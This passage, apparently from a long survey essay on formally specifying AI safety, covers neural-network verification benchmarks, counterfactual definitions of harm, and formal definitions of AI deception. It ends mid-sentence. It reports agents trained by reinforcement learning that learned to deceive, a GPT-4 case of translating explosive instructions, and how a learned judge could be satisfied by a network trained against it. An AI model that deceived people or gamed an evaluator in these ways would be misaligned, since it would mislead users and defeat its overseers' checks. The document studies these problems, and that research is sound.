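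Rotation is worse because even a slight turn of the camera moves sharp edges across the picture, changing some pixels from black to white. An ε large enough to permit that would permit every possible picture. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, instead describes the camera's movement. Its designers work out the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and verifiers must check every picture within those limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. This specification is closer to what people care about, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

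Sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer. The switch is right to cut the power when the temperature readings are 1.1 and 0, and to leave it on when they are 0.8 and 0. Because these inputs differ by only 0.3, the network isn't robust at the first one with ε at 0.3. The formula gives a false alarm by rejecting a network that makes no mistakes. A network that was robust at every possible input, with the same ε, would have to give the same answer everywhere, because one can get from any input to any other in steps no larger than ε. Researchers avoid this problem by checking only selected inputs, such as test pictures, and assuming that none of them is close to a point where the right answer changes.

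The formula also doesn't include the correct label, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. To exclude such cases, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and provably still labels correctly under every change up to ε. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

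Alberti and colleagues explain why the field settled on robustness. For images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to specify what a network should compute, but robustness still makes sense. A robustness specification needs only an example input and a limit on how much it may change, so a program can generate thousands of such specifications. I would add that a failure is informative even without a definition of the class, such as "dog".

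If two pictures look the same to people and a network labels one a dog and the other a cat, at least one label is wrong. A counterexample to robustness is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a proof of it is much weaker evidence that the labels are right.

### Sentences as points in space

A small change to a picture's pixel values almost always produces another picture, but sentences don't vary continuously. To verify a sentence classifier, researchers use a separate model, an embedding, to turn each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), then prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout some region of the vector space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the meanings of sentences. Most points in a region aren't the vector of any sentence, and sentences whose vectors fall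 inside it may differ in meaning.

In one example, a user says that they like chatting to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks about being human. If the vectors of both sentences lie in one region, a proof that the classifier treats the whole region as questions about being human is also a proof that it misclassifies the rephrased sentence.

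Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of sentences, one of 3,400 questions to which a chatbot should reply that it is a machine and one of 989 medical queries. They drew a region around each sentence and recorded how many regions a verifier called ERAN could prove. They also generated variants of the sentences by introducing typing errors, altering words and, for the medical queries only, rephrasing. They then counted how many of the 144,500 question variants and 11,209 medical variants fell inside any region.

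| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the sentence and some variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentence variants. For the medical queries, they contain 10 of 11,209, so reporting only the 97.86% verification rate would be very misleading. Boxes fitted to a sentence's own variants are verified more often and contain more variants than cubes with ε = 0.05.

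Casadio and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the points in each box that it classified worst. With Marabou, a more precise verifier, this raised the share of boxes proved from 11.69% to 45.12% for the robot questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical queries.

The figures for variants include those in regions that the verifier couldn't prove, so the 47.67% doesn't mean that a proof protects nearly half of the variants. The same kinds of program produced the variants used to build the boxes and those used to test them, and real users may word things quite differently. The variants also don't always keep their original meaning. For example, one rephrasing turned "How long will I be contagious?" into a question about how many years it would last.

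VNN-COMP now includes 1,080 regions based on this work. In 2026 two verifiers settled all of them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But each counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence a user could type, so some of the 662 may be false alarms. Similarly, some of the 418 proved regions may contain hardly any real sentences, and better verifiers won't solve either problem.

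### Comparing several runs

One hyperproperty that Bollig formalises is that a network which decides on loans should ignore sensitive features such as gender. Let *R* be the set of possible applicants and *K* the features that the network may use. Then

$$\forall x,x'\in R:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in K}x_i=x'_i\Big)\Rightarrow f(x)=f(x')$$

The formula requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. A verifier can check this by treating two copies of the network as one network with twice as many inputs. The formula does not rule out indirect discrimination. If *K* includes the applicant's postcode, a network can use it as a substitute for ethnicity and still pass.

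Bollig also gives a formula for the property that two networks agree on every input in some set. Proving that this property holds would let a developer safely replace a large network with a small one. VNN-LIB, the usual specification language for verifiers, couldn't express properties that involve several networks or several uses of one network until version 2.0, released in 2026.

The requirement that a model behave the same whether or not it believes someone is watching has the same form as the loan formula, with *K* as all the features that don't reveal an observer. If a network's only inputs are five readings from an aircraft, somebody could list those features. Although the formula is just as easy to write for a long conversation, almost any detail there might reveal an observer, so nobody knows what to put in *K*.

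### When the predicate is itself learned

If nobody can write a formula for a concept, a second network can take the formula's place. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network has learned to slant images of handwritten digits, and the specification requires a classifier to correctly label every image this network produces for a range of settings. Six verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. This specification describes a natural change far better than a pixel distance does, but it defines "slanted" as whatever the second network learned.

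In another benchmark, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the scene. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The best verifiers proved 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one open. Each proof shows only that the two networks agree, so it would still hold if both had learned to treat a vehicle at 20 metres as one at 30. Brian Cantwell Smith's term "relative consistency" describes this agreement well.

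The same problem would arise with a learned predicate for harm or deception. Suppose *D* is a network that accepts or rejects outputs, and *C* is the evaluators' concept of an acceptable output. A verifier might prove that *D* accepts *N*(*x*) for every *x* in some region. To conclude that the outputs are acceptable, somebody also has to establish that

$$D(y)\Rightarrow C(y)\quad\text{for every output } y \text{ that } N \text{ can produce there}$$

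No verifier can prove this, because *C* has no formal definition. Tests of *D* on labelled examples give only an average error rate. Even if *D* accepts only 1% of ordinary bad outputs, it might accept every bad output of a network trained to satisfy *D*.

A learned predicate gives a definite verdict in every case. If it is small, a verifier can also reason from its weights, which isn't feasible with an AI judge the size of a language model. But evaluators can't tell what the predicate requires by reading its weights. They can only test it on cases, so it is harder to validate than the aircraft property, where they can use a few lines of arithmetic to work out how late it applies.

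### How large a network can be verified

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second with 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Verifiers have also improved on older problems. The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within the limit of 116 seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

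The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness properties, some of which allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This benchmark can't confirm that result, because its designers removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

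Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Corsi and colleagues consider all existing verifiers far too limited for modern foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many robots. Casadio and colleagues list one method, randomised smoothing, that has been used on language models with about a billion parameters. It adds random noise to thousands of copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and it applies to this most common answer, not to the original model's answer.

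Corsi and colleagues instead keep the part that needs verifying small. In their robots, a foundation model interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a second network, which has only two layers of 32 neurons. This small network also receives the safety sensors' readings and chooses the action. The specification forbids certain actions for certain readings, whatever numbers the foundation model sends, so errors in interpreting the scene don't break the guarantee. The verifier certifies most of the small network's possible inputs as safe, with a small statistical margin of error, and a separate program checks the robot's actions for the remaining inputs. This combination produced no safety violations in three simulated settings.

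The guarantee covers only what the sensors detect, so an obstacle they miss falls outside the specification, as the moon did at Thule. This limitation is reasonable for collisions, because a distance reading is close to what people mean by "too near". No sensor measures harm or deception this directly, but developers can sometimes avoid the problem by setting rules for an agent's actions.

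## Defining harm

If a patient dies after taking a drug, whether the drug harmed her depends on what would have happened without it. Most formal definitions of harm therefore start from philosophers' counterfactual comparative account. As stated in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one most like ours apart from the missing event.

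Philosophers have tested this account mostly with examples about Batman. To illustrate the problem of pre-emption, they imagine that he dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that it didn't harm him. To illustrate the problem of omission, they imagine that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

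Hanna defends the account against the second story. Suppose the Joker talks Batman out of the gift. Hanna thinks the Joker then harms Robin a little. Because the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, Hanna concludes that Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna suspects people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only if they think it wrong. Evaluators may well have the same tendency.

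### A causal model of a lost file

To write such a comparison formally, researchers use structural causal models, which also appear in definitions of deception. A model of this kind consists of variables and equations that determine the value of some variables from others. Suppose an AI agent deletes the only copy of a user's file, and a clean-up script was due to delete it a second later. Four variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. *C* is whether someone scheduled the script, *A* whether the agent deletes the file, *S* whether the script deletes it, and *L* whether the user loses it. The equations are

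$$S = C \wedge \neg A, \qquad L = A \vee S$$

A diagram of the model would have arrows from *C* and *A* to *S*, and from *A* and *S* to *L*. The values of *C* and *A* come from outside the equations. Here both are 1, so *S* is 0 and *L* is 1.

To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set a variable to a different value and recalculate whatever depends on it. If *A* is 0, *S* becomes 1 and *L* remains 1. The user loses the file either way, just as Batman dies either way. Yet the agent destroyed the file. Under the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause, the agent's deletion caused the loss, because the definition lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing another. The script did not delete anything, so we may hold *S* at 0. If we then set *A* to 0, the file survives.

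### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build their definition on this notion of cause. They give every outcome *o* a utility **u**(*o*), a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and add a default utility *d*, which is roughly what that person could expect. An action *x* with outcome *o* harms the person if there is an alternative action *x′* for which two conditions hold:

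- **H1.** **u**(*o*) < *d*. The person ends up below the default.
- **H2.** Doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o′*. This means that *x* and *o* both happened, that switching to *x′* while holding some set of variables (possibly none) at their actual values would have given *o′*, and that *x* includes nothing irrelevant to this result.

For what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, there is a third condition:

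- **H3.** **u**(*o*) ≤ **u**(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that *x′* would really have had, with no variables held fixed.

Let keeping the file have utility 1 and losing it utility 0, with a default of 1. H1 holds because the user lost the file, and H2 holds because we can fix the script at its actual value. H3 holds because the outcome would have been equally bad without the agent's deletion. The agent therefore strictly harmed the user.

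Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default utility is the utility of having none. H1 therefore fails, so Batman did not harm him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, in the United States a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default, but not in European countries where nobody expects to tip.

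The definition needs both H1 and H2. An operation that can only bring temporary relief leaves the patient below the default of good health, but it doesn't harm her if no alternative would have gone better.

### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action *a* with a default action *ā* instead, and measure the size of the harm:

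$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *x* stands for circumstances the action can't affect, *y* is the actual outcome, and *U* is the person's utility. *Y*<sub>ā</sub> is the outcome the default action would have had. Nobody observes that outcome, so the formula averages over its possible values *y*\*, using a causal model to work out how probable each one is given what happened. It counts only the cases where the person would have been better off. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit *b*.

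Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage in expected utility over the default. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for the same amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they have the agent maximise *U* − λ*h*, where *U* is utility, *h* is harm, and a larger λ makes the agent more reluctant to cause harm.

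Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The model assumes that three traits are independent: being able to recover untreated, being resistant to treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2. For 1,000 patients, the figures work out as follows:

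| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 100 |

Of 1,000 patients, treatment 1 cures 600, and half of the other 400 recover by themselves. Treatment 2 kills 200 of 1,000, half of whom would have recovered by themselves. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, as in the paper. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, and any λ above zero gives the same preference.

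The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption of independence. The harm would be 0 if the allergy affected only people who would have died untreated, and 0.2 if it affected only people who would have recovered untreated. A clinical trial could not distinguish these cases, because the survival rates would be the same in each and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) analyse the same example. They use being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 2 would have saved 160 of the 200 patients who die after treatment 1. All 200 who die after treatment 2 count as harmed, because the treatment killed them.

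This arithmetic is also right, but the whole difference of four percentage points between the treatments comes from 40 patients who would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 kills 200 people, and treatment 1 would have saved all but these 40. They count as harmed by treatment 2, because it killed them before the disease could, but not by treatment 1, which merely failed to save them. It's hard to believe that they are the reason doctors prefer treatment 1, when treatment 2 also kills 100 people who needed no treatment.

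Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would be preferable to treatment 2. This follows if the doctor cares only about minimising harm. If she maximises *U* − λ*h*, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so doing nothing scores higher only when λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 to choose doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The results look sensible in that case, because a slightly lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. In the example with two treatments, a doctor using the same values would withhold a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%.

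### How the definitions are related

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues show how to recover the rival definition of Beckers and colleagues from their own when there is one action and one outcome, nothing is left to chance, and utility depends only on the outcome. They calculate the harm relative to every possible default action and take the largest result. If it is above zero and the person's utility is below *d*, the action is harmful under the rival definition. So in these simple cases, the rival definition amounts to comparing the action with the best alternative and ignoring anyone who is already doing well enough.

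Richens and colleagues add that under the same restrictions, strict harm is essentially identical to this, even in more complicated models. The lost file seems to be a counterexample. Deleting it was strictly harmful, but the formula for *h* gives zero whether the default is to delete the file or to leave it alone, because the user loses it either way.

They deal with pre-emption differently, by leaving some causal paths out of the comparison. If we ignore the path from *A* through *S*, the script stays inactive when the agent is inactive, and the harm rises from 0 to 1. They call this the direct harm and the original figure the total harm. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom, and that choosing paths needs a more principled analysis.

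But holding variables fixed, as their own definition allows, can also give the wrong answer. In Richens and colleagues' counterexample, a soldier is drowning within sight of two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt. The officer's inaction therefore counts as harming the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

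The definitions also differ in how hard they are to apply. Deciding whether an action was harmful under Beckers and colleagues' definition probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect most models of harm to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses has infinitely many possible actions.

### Three cases for evaluators

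Suppose an AI agent notices that an attacker is about to wipe a server but doesn't warn the owner, who loses her data. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, lists inaction and missed opportunities as harms. Evaluators would probably agree that the agent harmed the owner if its job was to monitor the server. Fewer would agree if it was working for somebody else and happened to see the attack.

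Richens and colleagues can give both verdicts by making a warning the default action for the first agent and silence the default for the second. Beckers and colleagues have trouble with the second agent. The attacker clearly harmed the owner, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of losing the data. But then the agent's silence harmed her too, since a warning would have saved the data. They could set a separate default utility for each agent, but that would come close to adopting default actions. Or they could accept, in the spirit of Hanna's argument, that both silent agents harmed the owner and that evaluators are confusing harm with blame.

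Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a poison, which he uses on someone. If the chatbot had refused, he would have found the same instructions elsewhere. This case has the same structure as the lost file. If refusing is the default, the total harm is zero. If there was only a 70% chance that he would have found the instructions, the total harm is 30% of the victim's loss. In both cases, the direct harm and the harm on Beckers and colleagues' definition are the whole loss. An evaluator needs the total harm to measure how much danger the chatbot adds, and the direct harm to determine whether it contributed to a poisoning. A chatbot would meet a specification that limits only total harm even if it gave out any instructions a determined user could find elsewhere.

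Finally, suppose an agent takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour because an attacker is about to erase all its records. Let normal service have utility 1, the outage 0.5 and the loss of the records 0. If doing nothing is the default action, the total harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.5. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, with a default utility of 1, the agent harmed the hospital but did not strictly harm it, because doing nothing would have been worse. The agent could therefore save the records if its specification forbade only strict harm, but not if it forbade all harm. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, says that a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination harms the child in some respect but probably not overall.

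### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a reply with the same main title as Richens and colleagues' paper, shows that counting the people harmed can rank treatments in a circle. It ranks six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure without side effects). In its invented example, a sixth of untreated patients have outcome 1 and the rest have outcome 4. On strong antibiotics, half have outcome 2 and half have outcome 5. On weak antibiotics, five-sixths have outcome 3 and a sixth have outcome 6. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics.

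A developer could make the same mistake with an AI agent by approving each new version that helps at least as many users as it harms compared with the last one. After two updates, most users might be worse off than with the original. But Richens and colleagues' rule avoids the circle if the default action stays the same, because *U* − λ*h* gives each option a single number. The example is therefore a good reason to keep the same default across comparisons and to consider how much each person gains or loses.

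Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the comparison of individual outcomes and call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. A trial can measure this without any assumption about what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. But under this definition, the two treatments for the deadly disease are equal, even though one of them kills people who would have lived.

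Richens and colleagues have a theorem against such proposals, which covers any rule that scores an agent only on its actions, circumstances and outcomes. They call an action needlessly harmful if another has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. If outcomes matter enough to the user and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, there is some change in the environment after which the rule favours a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained. The theorem uses their own definition of harm, so it won't persuade Sawant and Stensrud. But it means that anyone who accepts that definition can't replace it with a fixed score for outcomes.

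A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about what would have happened otherwise. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard counterfactual approach makes the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

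Structural causal models avoid this problem by assumption, because their equations allow only one outcome for each action once the outside variables have values. In the medical example, a patient's three traits determine what every treatment would do to her. If Wingårdh is right, this is an idealisation, and an author who relies on it should check how much the result changes when the traits affect only the probability of each outcome.

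### Defaults, utilities and variables

Someone still has to choose what goes into the definitions, and the choice of default usually matters most. Alastair Norcross imagines an agent who can press one of a hundred buttons to reduce a victim's agony. The button marked 0 would end the pain, but the agent presses 99, which barely reduces it. Pressing 99 benefits the victim compared with doing nothing, but Norcross thinks it obviously harms them, though Eggleston disputes this. An AI agent that could prevent all of a user's losses but deliberately prevents only 1% of them would likewise satisfy a specification whose default is inaction.

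Norcross concludes that the context of a conversation determines the right comparison. Eggleston objects that someone could then correctly say, "Yesterday I truthfully called this act harmful, but it wasn't." A formal specification at least avoids this problem, because it states the comparison. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes counting only the alternatives relevant to the question at hand, but someone still has to say which alternatives are relevant.

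Recent applications also leave the choice of baseline open. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the proportion of people who do worse under one action than under another, even though the first action is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to estimate from an AI system's behaviour how much harm it expects a decision to cause, again relative to a baseline that the user supplies.

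Most of a moral argument can depend on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing him harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients will die without the organs, so leaving the passer-by alone is harmless to them only if their default is no better than death.

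The choice of utilities can be just as decisive. Sawant and Stensrud score the six outcomes of tuberculosis in two ways that both rank the outcomes in the same order. One scoring makes strong antibiotics the best option and no treatment the worst, and the other reverses the ranking of the options.

Choosing a model's variables includes choosing which alternatives it contains. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and in that model the car harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If alerting him is added as an option, and he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

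Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, and that seems right in the car's case. Bob and the manufacturer can investigate whether an alert would have worked instead of arguing about the word "harm". Evaluators who disagree about the silent agent can likewise ask whether it owed the server's owner a warning. This is useful even if nobody can specify harm completely. But a developer can only prove an agent harmless relative to a stated default, and should say so.

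An author should set the rule for choosing defaults, like the criteria for a definition, before seeing the evaluators' verdicts. Some mismatches with those verdicts will remain under any rule. For example, under Beckers and colleagues' definition, any default utility that counts the sharpshooter as harming the drowning soldier also counts the officer as harming him. If evaluators agree that only the sharpshooter harmed him, they have found a fault in the definition.

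## Defining deception

Many philosophers think that nobody can deceive by accident. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. She has misled him by accident, which doesn't count as deception under this definition.

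People can deceive without lying, for example by staying silent or by packing a bag so that a thief will think they are going on holiday. They can even deceive by telling the truth. Suppose Pavel is going to Pinsk and tells Trofim so, expecting Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he is really going to Minsk. If Trofim believes what Pavel says, Pavel has tried to deceive him but failed.

The philosopher Thomas Carson discusses a weaker version, in which the deceiver merely doesn't believe the claim is true. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under the weaker version but not under the traditional one.

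### The weak defender

In 2023 the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues turned this view into a formal definition. They used causal games, which are causal models in which several agents make decisions and receive utility. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if

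1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here depend only on what agents do or would do. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express this as

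$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_Y]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's policy π. The right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂ when the outcomes *Y* are guaranteed to turn out as they would have under π. *Y* must include only what the inequality needs, which excludes side effects. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intended only the payment. He would have had no reason to set the fire if the payment were guaranteed, but he would still have had a reason if only the car's destruction were guaranteed.

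In Sahbane and colleagues' main example, *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. *S* knows which, but *T* does not. *S* defends or retreats, then *T* sees this and decides whether to attack. *T* gets 1 for attacking a weak *S* or sparing a strong one, and otherwise 0. *S* gets 2 if *T* doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

*S*'s best policy is always to defend, and *T*'s is to attack only if *S* retreats. *T* can't do better, because a defender is strong nine times out of ten. A weak *S* then faces this choice:

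| Weak *S* | *T*'s response | *S* gets | *T* gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends | Doesn't attack | 2 | 0 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

*T* would have attacked if it had seen that *S* was weak, but not if it had seen that *S* was strong. Since *T* doesn't attack, it acts as though it had seen a strong *S*, so it falsely believes that *S* is strong.

We test for intention by comparing *S*'s policy of always defending with the honest policy of retreating when weak. Always defending averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The honest policy would average 3 if *T* were certain not to attack, so *S* defends when weak to prevent the attack.

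*S* also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it saw. But for the same reason it doesn't believe that it is weak, although it has seen that it is. An agent can meet the third condition just by ignoring whether the proposition is true, which can produce false alarms. Suppose a hotel's booking agent offers everyone a discount. One customer accepts, but she wouldn't have booked without her mistaken memory that the hotel has a pool. The agent offered the discount to get the booking, and her belief is false. Because the agent's offer doesn't depend on whether there is a pool, the agent doesn't believe there is one. All three conditions hold, yet the agent did nothing to suggest a pool. Requiring *S* to have caused the false belief, as the philosophical definitions do, would remove this false alarm.

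### Tests on trained agents and GPT-4

Sahbane and colleagues trained *S* by reinforcement learning in this game and one other. In the other, *T* bets on a number that only *S* knows, and *S* sends *T* a message about it. *S* gains when *T* bets correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. Without a safeguard, *S* learned to deceive in both games. With a shield, a program that rejects any policy that meets the definition of deception, *S* learned the best honest policy in both.

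Another method cut the link between *S*'s action and *T*'s decision during training. This worked in the war game, but in the betting game *S* learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing *T*. These results are early because each game has a single step, the shield has only two situations to check in one game and six in the other, and *T*'s policy never changes.

Nobody can read the utilities directly from larger systems, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural kind of intention, which an observer tests by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the inequality above if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

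Ward and colleagues apply the test to the video-game agents that learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin always lay. When researchers put a coin in front of such an agent, it ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also tried single conversations with GPT-4, without measuring rates. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to make the user get help.

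The test worked less well in another conversation, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. This difficulty applies to language models generally, because guaranteeing an outcome in a conversation usually means adding words to the prompt, and the model may react to those words for other reasons. In a game, an experimenter can fix *T*'s decision without telling *S* anything else.

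### Definitions by effect

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception without referring to intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to an action that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. The belief needn't be false. If an agent wrongly thinks a server is down and, to avoid blame, tells its user that the server is up, the agent has deceived the user with a true statement. On the traditional definition this is only attempted deception, though evaluators would probably want to catch it. The survey's definition still depends on what the sender believes.

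Chen and colleagues look for three signs that distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up without any strategy. The false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, drop the speaker's belief as well. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

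$$R=\frac{\lVert\phi-b_{\text{end}}\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_{\text{start}}\rVert_1}{n}$$

Here φ lists the facts as ones and zeros, *b* is the listener's degree of belief in each, and *n* is the number of things the speaker said. The double bars mean the sum of the errors in those beliefs. If a house has no garage and a seller's one message raises a buyer's confidence that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9, *R* is 0.4.

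Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with the share of utterances that an AI judge called deceptive, and 0.61 with the share it called false. This suggests that people care more about how badly a listener ends up misled than about how many false sentences the speaker uses. The speakers knew the true facts and had a goal, such as getting a buyer to visit the house, so the dialogues offered little chance to see how people rate honest mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that intention is irrelevant to them.

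Developers can also train against such a measure. In the house-selling task, the model trained with Abdulhai and colleagues' best method had an average misalignment of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

### Looking for deception on benign prompts

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception that no prompt had encouraged. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. Some chains were complete, and others lacked one link. Their intention score is

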